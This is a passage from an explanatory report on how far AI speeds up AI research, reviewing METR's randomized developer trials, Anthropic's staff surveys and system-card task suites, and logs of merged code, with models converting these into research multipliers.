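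None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this result doesn't show that models can't invent. Good researchers did well on these tasks by adapting and combining known methods, so the benchmark provides little evidence about who would have the next important idea.

If Opus 5.5 had the same advantage over a lab's own researchers and designed all of their experiments, the effect would be like having 2.3 times the experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, algorithmic progress would be about 1.45 times as fast (95% range: 1.07 to 1.94), on top of any gain from faster coding. This is much smaller than the fivefold jump from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher in *AI 2027*, but Opus 5.5 is far from a superhuman researcher.

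Better research taste could also help progress sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point of model capability raises labor uplift by 9%, but they left out taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that better taste adds the equivalent of about 15% more experiment compute per point. If AI directed every experiment and no research spending went to people, this would be enough for self-sustaining progress under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still went to people, it would be enough under far fewer of those assumptions, and under none if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.

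In early 2026, labs were not close to handing over that much. Kanke cites METR's assessment of agents inside four frontier labs in February and March, which found no sign that any lab was letting agents decide its research priorities or budget.

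## What controlled trials and timed tasks show

Anthropic's 4x figure and most others like it come from people's own impressions of how much AI helps them. Researchers can test such impressions with a randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and time each one. The two sets of tasks are alike on average, so AI is the most likely cause of any large difference in time. METR ran the best-known trials, which involved open-source software developers, not researchers at frontier labs.

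### The early-2025 trial

For the first trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do their normal work between February and June 2025.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

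In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) explain that the tasks had to be listed before the coin flip because AI can raise the number of lines of code or completed tasks, which earlier field studies counted, without making anyone more productive. Developers may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several.

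The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In other words, AI made the developers about 0.84 times as fast. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for that.)

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

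Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The projects were large and complex, and the developers already knew them very well. The developers were also too optimistic about AI, which helps explain why they used it even when it slowed them down, though they were free not to.

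Earlier trials, with older AI tools, had found gains. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI coding assistant. Less experienced developers gained more. Some of the difference may also arise because these experiments counted completed tasks instead of timing them.

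A trial with 16 people can't show how much effects vary from one setting to another. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if AI's effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The results could plausibly range from 55% less time on tasks to 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. The 19% slowdown therefore describes particular people in early 2025, using tools that are now long out of date.

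### A gap of 40 percentage points

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

Experts' forecasts were further off. METR gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning specialists by 38%.

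The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual task times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

There is no obvious way to correct later surveys by the same amount. If a researcher reports being 4 times as fast, they are reporting that they take 75% less time. Adding back 39 percentage points gives 36% less time, or a speed-up of about 1.6x, while dividing the reported speed by 1.5 gives 2.7x. The size of the error may also have changed, since large speed-ups might be easier to notice than small ones, or people might find it harder to judge their time now that they run several agents at once. METR knows of no other study that has collected survey answers and trial results for the same people on the same measure.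 The trial does show that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. By then, many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
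|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR published the results in February 2026 and said developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

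The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Holding back even one such task can change the result completely. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 4% of the time on them. The developer also has one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the trial finds a speed-up of 1.04x. With all ten, the total falls from 38 hours to about 19, a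 speed-up of 2x. METR points out that most developers and tasks seem to have been unaffected, which limits the bias. But in this example nine tasks out of ten are unaffected, and the trial still misses almost the whole speed-up. (If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on the large task, however, 2x overstates what AI was worth.)

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Others let an agent work on one task while they did another, so they weren't sure how many hours to report. METR believes its estimates are probably lower bounds, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable."

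An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), looked for larger gains within the same data. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. The larger gain on tasks where developers expected AI to help fits METR's explanation, because developers tended to hold those tasks back. However, a reanalysis cannot measure the speed-up on tasks that were never submitted.

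### From a timed task to the multiplier

Even a trial without these problems would measure something much narrower than the progress multiplier. It times tasks chosen in advance, so it leaves out anything people would do differently if they knew they had AI, such as starting a new project or trying more ideas. METR's developers chose their tasks knowing that AI would be available for about half of them. METR suspects that the tasks they chose fell somewhere between what they would have done without AI and what they would have done with it, so the result doesn't measure the speedup on either set of tasks.

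The developers also did not have to share a limited supply of chips. If every employee of a frontier lab became 1.22 times as fast at everything, as the returning developers were at their tasks, the lab's progress multiplier would be about 1.1x under Greenblatt's rule. The confidence interval would run from 0.95x to 1.3x, before counting uncertainty about the rule itself. Lab staff may well have gained more speed than the returning developers in late 2025, since METR's trial probably missed the keenest AI users.

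Trials also get more expensive as AI improves. The first one took about 490 hours of developers' time, or around $74,000 at $150 an hour. Suppose METR now timed two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without, and each would take an eight-hour day with AI. If AI made no difference, the pair would take 16 hours and cost $2,400. If AI made people 10 times as fast, the task without AI would take two working weeks, and the pair would take 88 hours and cost $13,200. It would also be harder to find people willing to work for two weeks without AI.

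METR has suggested several other designs. One is a short, intensive experiment with higher pay, which might persuade more people to do all their assigned tasks. Another would assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. People would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring speed-up without a control group. Experts would estimate how long a task takes without AI, for example 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and engineers would then do it with the latest AI. Testing each new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each might cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with specialists in a field like AI research. The method's weakness is that the experts' estimates may be wrong. If the interpreter would really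 take 40 hours without AI, the true speed-up is half the reported one.

### Experiments with researchers in 2026

In its fixed-task pilot, published in November 2026, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI.

The task, speeding up a training script, is much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in open-source software. METR found that people did it 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show how much faster either model made them than working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast; if Opus 4.6 made them 3 times as fast, Fable 5 made them 5.4 times as fast. Researchers could compare each new model with the last and link the results back to a model that someone had compared with working by hand. But errors would multiply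 with each comparison, and a single task can't represent everything a researcher does.

*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, reports another 2026 experiment, a crossover in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers each worked both with and without AI. The median participant completed more than twice as much of the task with AI. But the median score on technical questions about the code they had produced was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. A researcher who understands the code less well may find it harder to tell whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, so some of the time saved on coding could be lost later. A trial that ends when the code is finished would not measure that loss.

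In a smaller study, *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to choose a question, run a study and write it up, using any of several AI tools. According to the subtitle, the AI worked but the research didn't. The study had no comparison group working without AI, and few teams could produce good research in 100 minutes with or without it, so the results can't be used to estimate how much AI helped.

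None of these experiments compares frontier lab researchers with and without AI on their own projects.

### Task suites in system cards

Labs more often test the AI by itself. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Many include results from a suite of AI research tasks. The AI might have to speed up a training program, or get the best score it can from a small model with a fixed amount of compute. A program then scores the result, sometimes against what human experts achieved.

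In a preliminary evaluation for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested how well Opus 5.5 judged conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Answering either question from scores on five tasks requires further assumptions about how the company works.

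The scores can also look more dramatic than they are. Data Science Dojo reports that on one of Anthropic's tests, the company's Mythos 5 model sped up the training of a small model by 69.61x. That figure measures how much faster the training ran after the AI had improved it, not how much faster anyone did research. It also depends heavily on how slow the original program was. Skilled engineers have already spent years improving a lab's main training code, so there is much less room to speed it up.

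Even if AI did make people 70 times as fast at this kind of work, a lab that spent a tenth of its research time on it would get through its research only 1.11 times as fast. The rest of the research is also harder to automate. Whoever wrote the test chose a problem worth solving, made sure it had a solution and supplied a score that the AI could check any number of times. In a research program, researchers have to do all of that themselves, and they may find out months later that they chose the wrong problem.

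Even for ordinary code, passing the test may not be enough. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code that recent AI agents had written for a popular benchmark. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the automatic tests. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues had found that agents often got the main part of a task right but left out documentation or tests of their own.

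Epoch AI found a similar gap in late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard the organization expects of its employees. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a new test, InnovationEval, and concluded from early evidence that AI could not yet do so. Neither result puts a limit on the multiplier, because a model that can't replace an employee can still greatly speed up that employee's work.

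### When tests stop being informative

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly every task. If one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and the next solves 49, the second may still be far better at projects longer than anything in the test.

Saturation has already affected METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. METR can measure this length only if the suite includes tasks that the model usually fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in an update called Time Horizon 1.1, but acknowledged that even this version had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). By early 2026, METR considered the updated suite nearly saturated too. With so few failures, one or two tasks can change the estimate considerably, and the true horizon may be longer than any task in the suite.

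Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because, as in trials, skilled people have to do the tasks so that testers can time them. A 200-hour task takes one person five weeks of full-time work. New models may arrive faster than testers can build tasks that are hard enough for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

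Saturation matters most for safety decisions. When models failed most research tasks, a lab could cite the failures as evidence that AI wasn't close to doing its researchers' jobs. Once a model passes, the lab loses that evidence, but it still can't conclude that the model can do the job, because the tests leave out so much of it. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4.6, so it relied on the opinions of 16 employees.

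## What researchers and engineers report about their own speed-up

Those 16 employees gave their opinions in one of a series of staff surveys that Anthropic has run as its models improved. A survey is cheap and can cover unreleased models and a person's whole job, including parts that no trial or benchmark reproduces. But the answers are impressions, and Anthropic has kept changing the respondents and the questions.

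### Anthropic's surveys, model by model

In the August 2025 study mentioned earlier, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive, or 1.5x. The *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for that study, also asked them to recall what share of their work had involved AI a year before. The answer options were bands 20 percentage points wide, so someone whose share rose from 41% to 59% would have ticked the same box for both years.

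For the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate how much the model increased their productivity. They first spent more than two hours trying it on their own research tasks and taking notes. The median estimate was 2x and the mean was 3.2x. The estimates varied widely, even though all 18 people worked at the same company and used the same tool heavily. Nine reported less than 2x, so the other nine must have averaged more than 4.4x.

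Anthropic also asked them whether Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. It had decided to treat the model as below its safety threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median uplift was under 3x. Nobody thought the model had reached the threshold, though two people called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats.

The February 2026 survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 participants, and this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. Anthropic asked them whether three months of better tools and scaffolding would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said "likely" or "already", several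 of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of their own uplift. All five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Their estimates of productivity uplift ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. Without one answer of 8x, the mean would be about 2.2x.

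Anthropic reported two surveys for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the first, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that discussing the answers would lower these numbers, as it had in February, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

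The 4x figure comes from the second survey, which METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said only that the question was about the uplift that technical staff experience "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, and 4x is roughly their geometric mean. Anthropic took the figure seriously but estimated that the uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast. It later published more about the poll in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card.

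According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12x by November 2026. This is the largest of the figures but also the weakest, because informal reports come without a fixed question, a sample size or a spread of answers.

| Date and model | Who answered | Self-reported productivity uplift at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, models then in use | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x |
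| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly very heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in more varied roles | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 staff on Slack | Geometric mean about 4x |
| Late 2026, informal reports | Unspecified | About 12x |

The figures in the last column don't establish a trend, because the surveys used different groups of people and different kinds of average. A reader of the Redwood Research post divided the 4x for Mythos Preview by the 2.5x for Opus 4.6 and concluded that the newer model was 59% better for productivity. The 4x is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers and can't exceed the ordinary mean, so using ordinary means for both models would show an increase at least as large. But the 130 people on Slack and the 16 people chosen for their varied roles may also differ in how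 much they use AI, and the published averages don't separate that from the effect of a better model.

### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic relied on the Opus 4.6 survey when it argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the model posed very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. In May 2026 METR published a review that found the survey to be little evidence either way. METR criticized the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers about uplift. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

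The sample was small. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all of them had said no, as many as 17% of its staff could have believed the opposite (at the 95% confidence level). The published question was also coarse. Someone who thought the model had a 45% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months would have given the same answer as someone who put the chance at 1%.

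METR also objected to Anthropic's overall argument on the grounds that AI could substantially accelerate research well before it can automate it. Asking about replacing employees would not reveal this speed-up.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

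### Lower estimates from April and February

In the same month as Anthropic's 4x figure, Greenblatt guessed that serial labor acceleration from Mythos Preview was 1.55x across all of the staff's work and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. The corresponding figure for Opus 4.5 was around 1.3x, so Greenblatt thought AI's contribution was growing quickly. These guesses draw partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Greenblatt believed that reasonably informed employees who had thought about the question in detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

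In a podcast released on February 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that coding models were providing perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier, according to a reader of the Redwood Research post who quoted him. The Opus 4.6 survey, published the same month, had a median of 2x.

The two figures may not conflict, because Amodei seems to have been talking about the company's output and the staff about their own productivity. If Amodei meant algorithmic progress, Greenblatt's rule implies that the staff were working only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The figures agree if the labor exponent is about 0.25, which turns 2x labor into 1.19x progress. Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double progress implies roughly the same exponent. Amodei and the staff could therefore both be right if compute matters as much as Anthropic appears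 to think. If Greenblatt's exponent is closer to the truth, either at least one of them was wrong or the staff were reporting their speed-up on individual tasks.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR tried to improve on such surveys with a larger one between February and April 2026. The 349 participants included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

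METR found most survey participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200. METR dropped 10 of the 359 responses because they contained too many contradictions or impossible answers, such as more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind.

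The median gain was between 1.4x and 2x in the value of people's work and 3x in their speed. The range for value comes from three questions. Two of them, about months and copies of oneself, appear earlier, and the third asked what fraction of the value of their work people would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should answer a half, but the months and fraction questions gave noticeably different results. A change of wording can therefore move the median by about as much as the effects people are arguing about.

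METR also asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median participant recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

The rise from 1.3x to 2x may be more reliable than either number. If people overestimate AI's value by the same factor every year, dividing one figure by the other cancels the error, and AI's contribution grew by about 1.5x in a year. But the same people gave both answers at the same time, so their memory of 2025 could reflect a belief that AI has improved a great deal since. Their 1.3x is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed they had, although those developers were in fact slower with AI.

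METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the gap between believed and measured speed-up in that trial, which may have led them to give lower, more accurate estimates. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected, that their work was less suited to AI, or that they had less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

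At the other extreme, seven people gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR looked into each case:

| Cases | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public work was available, and the gain in value was clearly overstated |
| 2 | The person's description of what agents could do seemed doubtful |
| 1 | Agents were doing an impressive amount of useful work, but the gain was probably in speed or quantity |
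| 2 | Too little information to judge |

METR found no clear support for a tenfold gain in value in any of the seven cases. METR admits that this check was informal and left a lot of room for its own bias, and the people it checked did not necessarily work at frontier labs. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the 12x reports from Anthropic, at least if they refer to value. The case with the productive agents suggests that a large figure can reflect something real other than the value of the work.

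### Inside and outside the labs

People's expectations about AI research also depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

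The interviews covered what automated research would look like, what might slow it down and how dangerous it could be. They did not produce an estimate of the present speed-up, but they help explain why estimates might differ between groups. Seventeen participants described AI getting better at programming and then gradually taking over research. One frontier lab researcher expected tools that would add "5x" to coding speed. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit.

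Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would require conceptual breakthroughs. All the frontier company researchers said colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and were encouraged to do so. Some academics had hardly considered the subject, and one PhD student said raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

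Lab researchers attributed the difference to having watched several years of progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. But participants also said that people who believe strongly in AI tend to leave universities for the labs, and the more skeptical ones added that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too. Peer review rewards criticism, and one lab researcher said that an academic who talks about these scenarios may fear losing funding. We can't tell from the interviews how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

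Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through the interviewers' contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. Field alone developed the categories for analyzing the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions on the main questions. The split between labs and universities is plausible, but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only seven and nine people.

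### Which way the answers are likely to be wrong

#### Substitution

When people shift towards tasks that AI makes quick, known as substitution, their self-reported speed-ups rise if they report speed instead of value. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff report speed, by comparing how long their current tasks take with how long the same tasks would take without AI.

In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. If Anthropic's 4x is a gain in speed and the same ratio applies to its staff, their gain in value would be about 1.9x to 2.7x. The conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a different population. METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value.

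Running several agents at once may make the problem worse. Five agents can save five times as many hours as one, but the fifth is probably working on something less important than the first. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the study of seven employees' sessions described earlier, greater use of parallel agents seemed to go with larger time savings. METR treats those savings as a soft upper bound on true uplift and judges the real productivity gain to be substantially lower.

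#### Enthusiasm

People who are impressed by a new model may overrate how much it helps them. The developers in METR's first trial did so even though they had just finished the tasks they were judging. One reader of the Redwood Research post suggested that this happens because people who have just received a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their time and now go quickly, but haven't yet noticed which slower tasks have become the bottleneck.

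In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, several people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people had first thought or different from it. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had missed or underrated. But if the same people answered a poll about uplift during those weeks, their answers were probably too high.

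#### Selection

People who answer surveys about AI are probably keener on it than those who don't. METR's survey had a 2% response rate, so this could have skewed its sample a lot. Respondents who reported using AI more also reported larger gains, so a sample that overrepresents heavy users will give a higher figure than the staff as a whole would. The correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because people who use AI more may well benefit more.

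Anthropic surveyed a group of heavy users and later a broader group. The mean reported speed-up fell from 3.2x to 2.5x, although the model had improved in between. Anthropic attributed the drop to the change of sample. But the median stayed at 2x, so the heavy users may have differed mainly in including a few people with very large gains. With 18 people in one group and 16 in the other, chance could also explain the difference.

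A broader sample can also mislead, because it includes more people with little experience of a model, who, as Anthropic notes, can't easily judge what it can do. An infrastructure engineer who has barely tried the latest agent might report a small gain because the agent doesn't help much, or because the engineer hasn't learned to use it.

#### Company incentives

A company's incentives can lead it to overstate or understate its figures. A large uplift suggests to customers and investors that the product is valuable. One reader of the Redwood Research post argued that frontier AI researchers also have stronger reasons than ordinary programmers to believe their model is exceptionally good.

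However, Anthropic uses these surveys to decide whether a model has reached a safety threshold that requires stricter and more expensive safeguards, so a low figure is more convenient for the company. Both known problems with the February survey lowered the count. Anthropic recorded the missing answer as a "no", and it described follow-up conversations only with the five people who had said yes. Those conversations would not have revealed whether any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite way.

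This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to influence the result. The five had good reasons to reconsider, and Anthropic published their original answers. It also published the 4x figure in April, when doing so made it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. But given these incentives, an outsider can't assume a company's figure is too high just because the company sells the product.

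#### Overcorrecting

People who know about these biases may discount surveys too heavily. In the discussion of the Redwood Research post, one reader proposed adjusting Anthropic's 4x by the error in METR's first trial, which gave at most 1.5x. Another complained that the skeptics wouldn't believe a survey whatever it found.

The second reader had a point about at least one way of making the correction, which is to subtract the trial's error of 39 percentage points from every reported time saving. Even a saving of 100% would then shrink to 61%, so the corrected figure could never show AI making people more than about 2.6 times as fast. A report of 12x would become 2.1x, and moderate and enormous speed-ups would come out nearly the same.

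Surveys probably include too many AI enthusiasts, while METR's second trial included too few, so the true speed-up may lie between their estimates. If METR's employees lowered their own answers because of the first trial, those answers may also be too low.

### Asking better questions

METR recommends that labs ask about value instead of speed and define value carefully. It also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about the people they oversee, because these respondents may be less attached to their own way of working and are closer to decisions about AI spending. In its review of the Risk Report, METR asked Anthropic for larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of acceleration.

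Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent on it, and to say plainly if it doesn't think the survey means much. Greenblatt also wants the company and its senior researchers to say how large they believe the speed-up is, using a precise definition such as serial labor acceleration. Ideally, an outside organization would run the surveys the same way at every lab. But Greenblatt cares less about an unbiased sample than about hearing from employees who fully understand the definitions and have thought about AI forecasting. Such people are less likely to confuse speed with value, but they may share assumptions about where AI is heading, the kind of selection that Field and colleagues' participants described at the labs.

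METR would also like participants' answers to have consequences for them. It asked participants how much salary they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with a language model and because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. A better version would take AI away from some participants for a month, to give people a reason to answer realistically, and would also ask employers how much money they would accept for their staff to lose access.

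METR wants to repeat its survey inside major AI companies and to question the same people again over time. It could then compare the 2.5x that participants expected for March 2027 with what they report that month. This would reveal people whose answers drift with the latest model, but not those who overestimate their gains by the same factor every year.

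## What records of code, experiments and agent use show

Frontier labs log how much code each engineer adds, how many experiments run and how long AI agents work. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures from such logs in 2026. These counts are more reliable than employees' memories, but it is harder to work out how much research they represent.

### Merged code at Anthropic

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic counted the lines of code merged into its shared codebase per engineer per day. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

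| Quarter | Code per engineer per day, relative to the period before 2025 | Share written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5x | More than half |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8x | |
| Q2 2026 | 8x | Over 80% (May) |
| Q3 2026 | Over 45x | Over 90% (September) |

The last row comes from a filing that Anthropic made in November for its planned stock market listing, so the company may have counted differently. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presents the figure in its headline as 45 times higher productivity, but Anthropic stressed in the filing that the figure measures the volume of code and not an equivalent gain in productivity. The company had already called the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

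The share of code written by Claude is even less informative. If engineers merged 8 times as much code as before 2025 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was still 1.6 times their old total. If they merged 45 times as much and Claude wrote 90%, the remainder would be about 4.5 times the old total. Engineers are surely not typing that much more by hand. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that it fails to trace. People may therefore have nearly stopped writing code by hand, in which case the share can't rise much further, however much more useful Claude becomes.

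Code volume has also risen sharply elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026. The productivity of the world's programmers is unlikely to have grown 14-fold over the same period.

In one of Anthropic's examples of what the extra code achieved, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. METR (2026) cautions that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report successes.

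Faster coding has also moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so an automated reviewer now checks every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

### From 8x code to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much serial labor acceleration an eightfold increase in code implies. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and considered 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree.

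Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 50%. If code rises 8-fold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Code may be a poor substitute for a researcher's other work, so Kwa also tried constant-elasticity functions like those used earlier for labor and compute, with σ now measuring how easily code replaces that other work. The answer barely changed. If σ is 0.5, researchers soon have all the code they need and turn to other things. They would merge 8 times as much code only if AI made them 23 times as fast at coding, and most of their benefit would come from the time this freed. If σ is 2, they would spend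 most of their day coding, so a 4.8x speed-up in coding would be enough.

This stability depends on a coincidence. The effect of σ on the result cancels out, to a first approximation, when code has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and 8 happens to be close to that. Applying Kwa's equations to the later 45x gives a much wider range:

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding, at 8x code | Researcher uplift, at 8x code | Speed-up per hour of coding, at 45x code | Researcher uplift, at 45x code |
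|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 2.75x | 550x | 3.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 2.83x | 45x | 6.7x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 2.91x | 23x | 12.2x |

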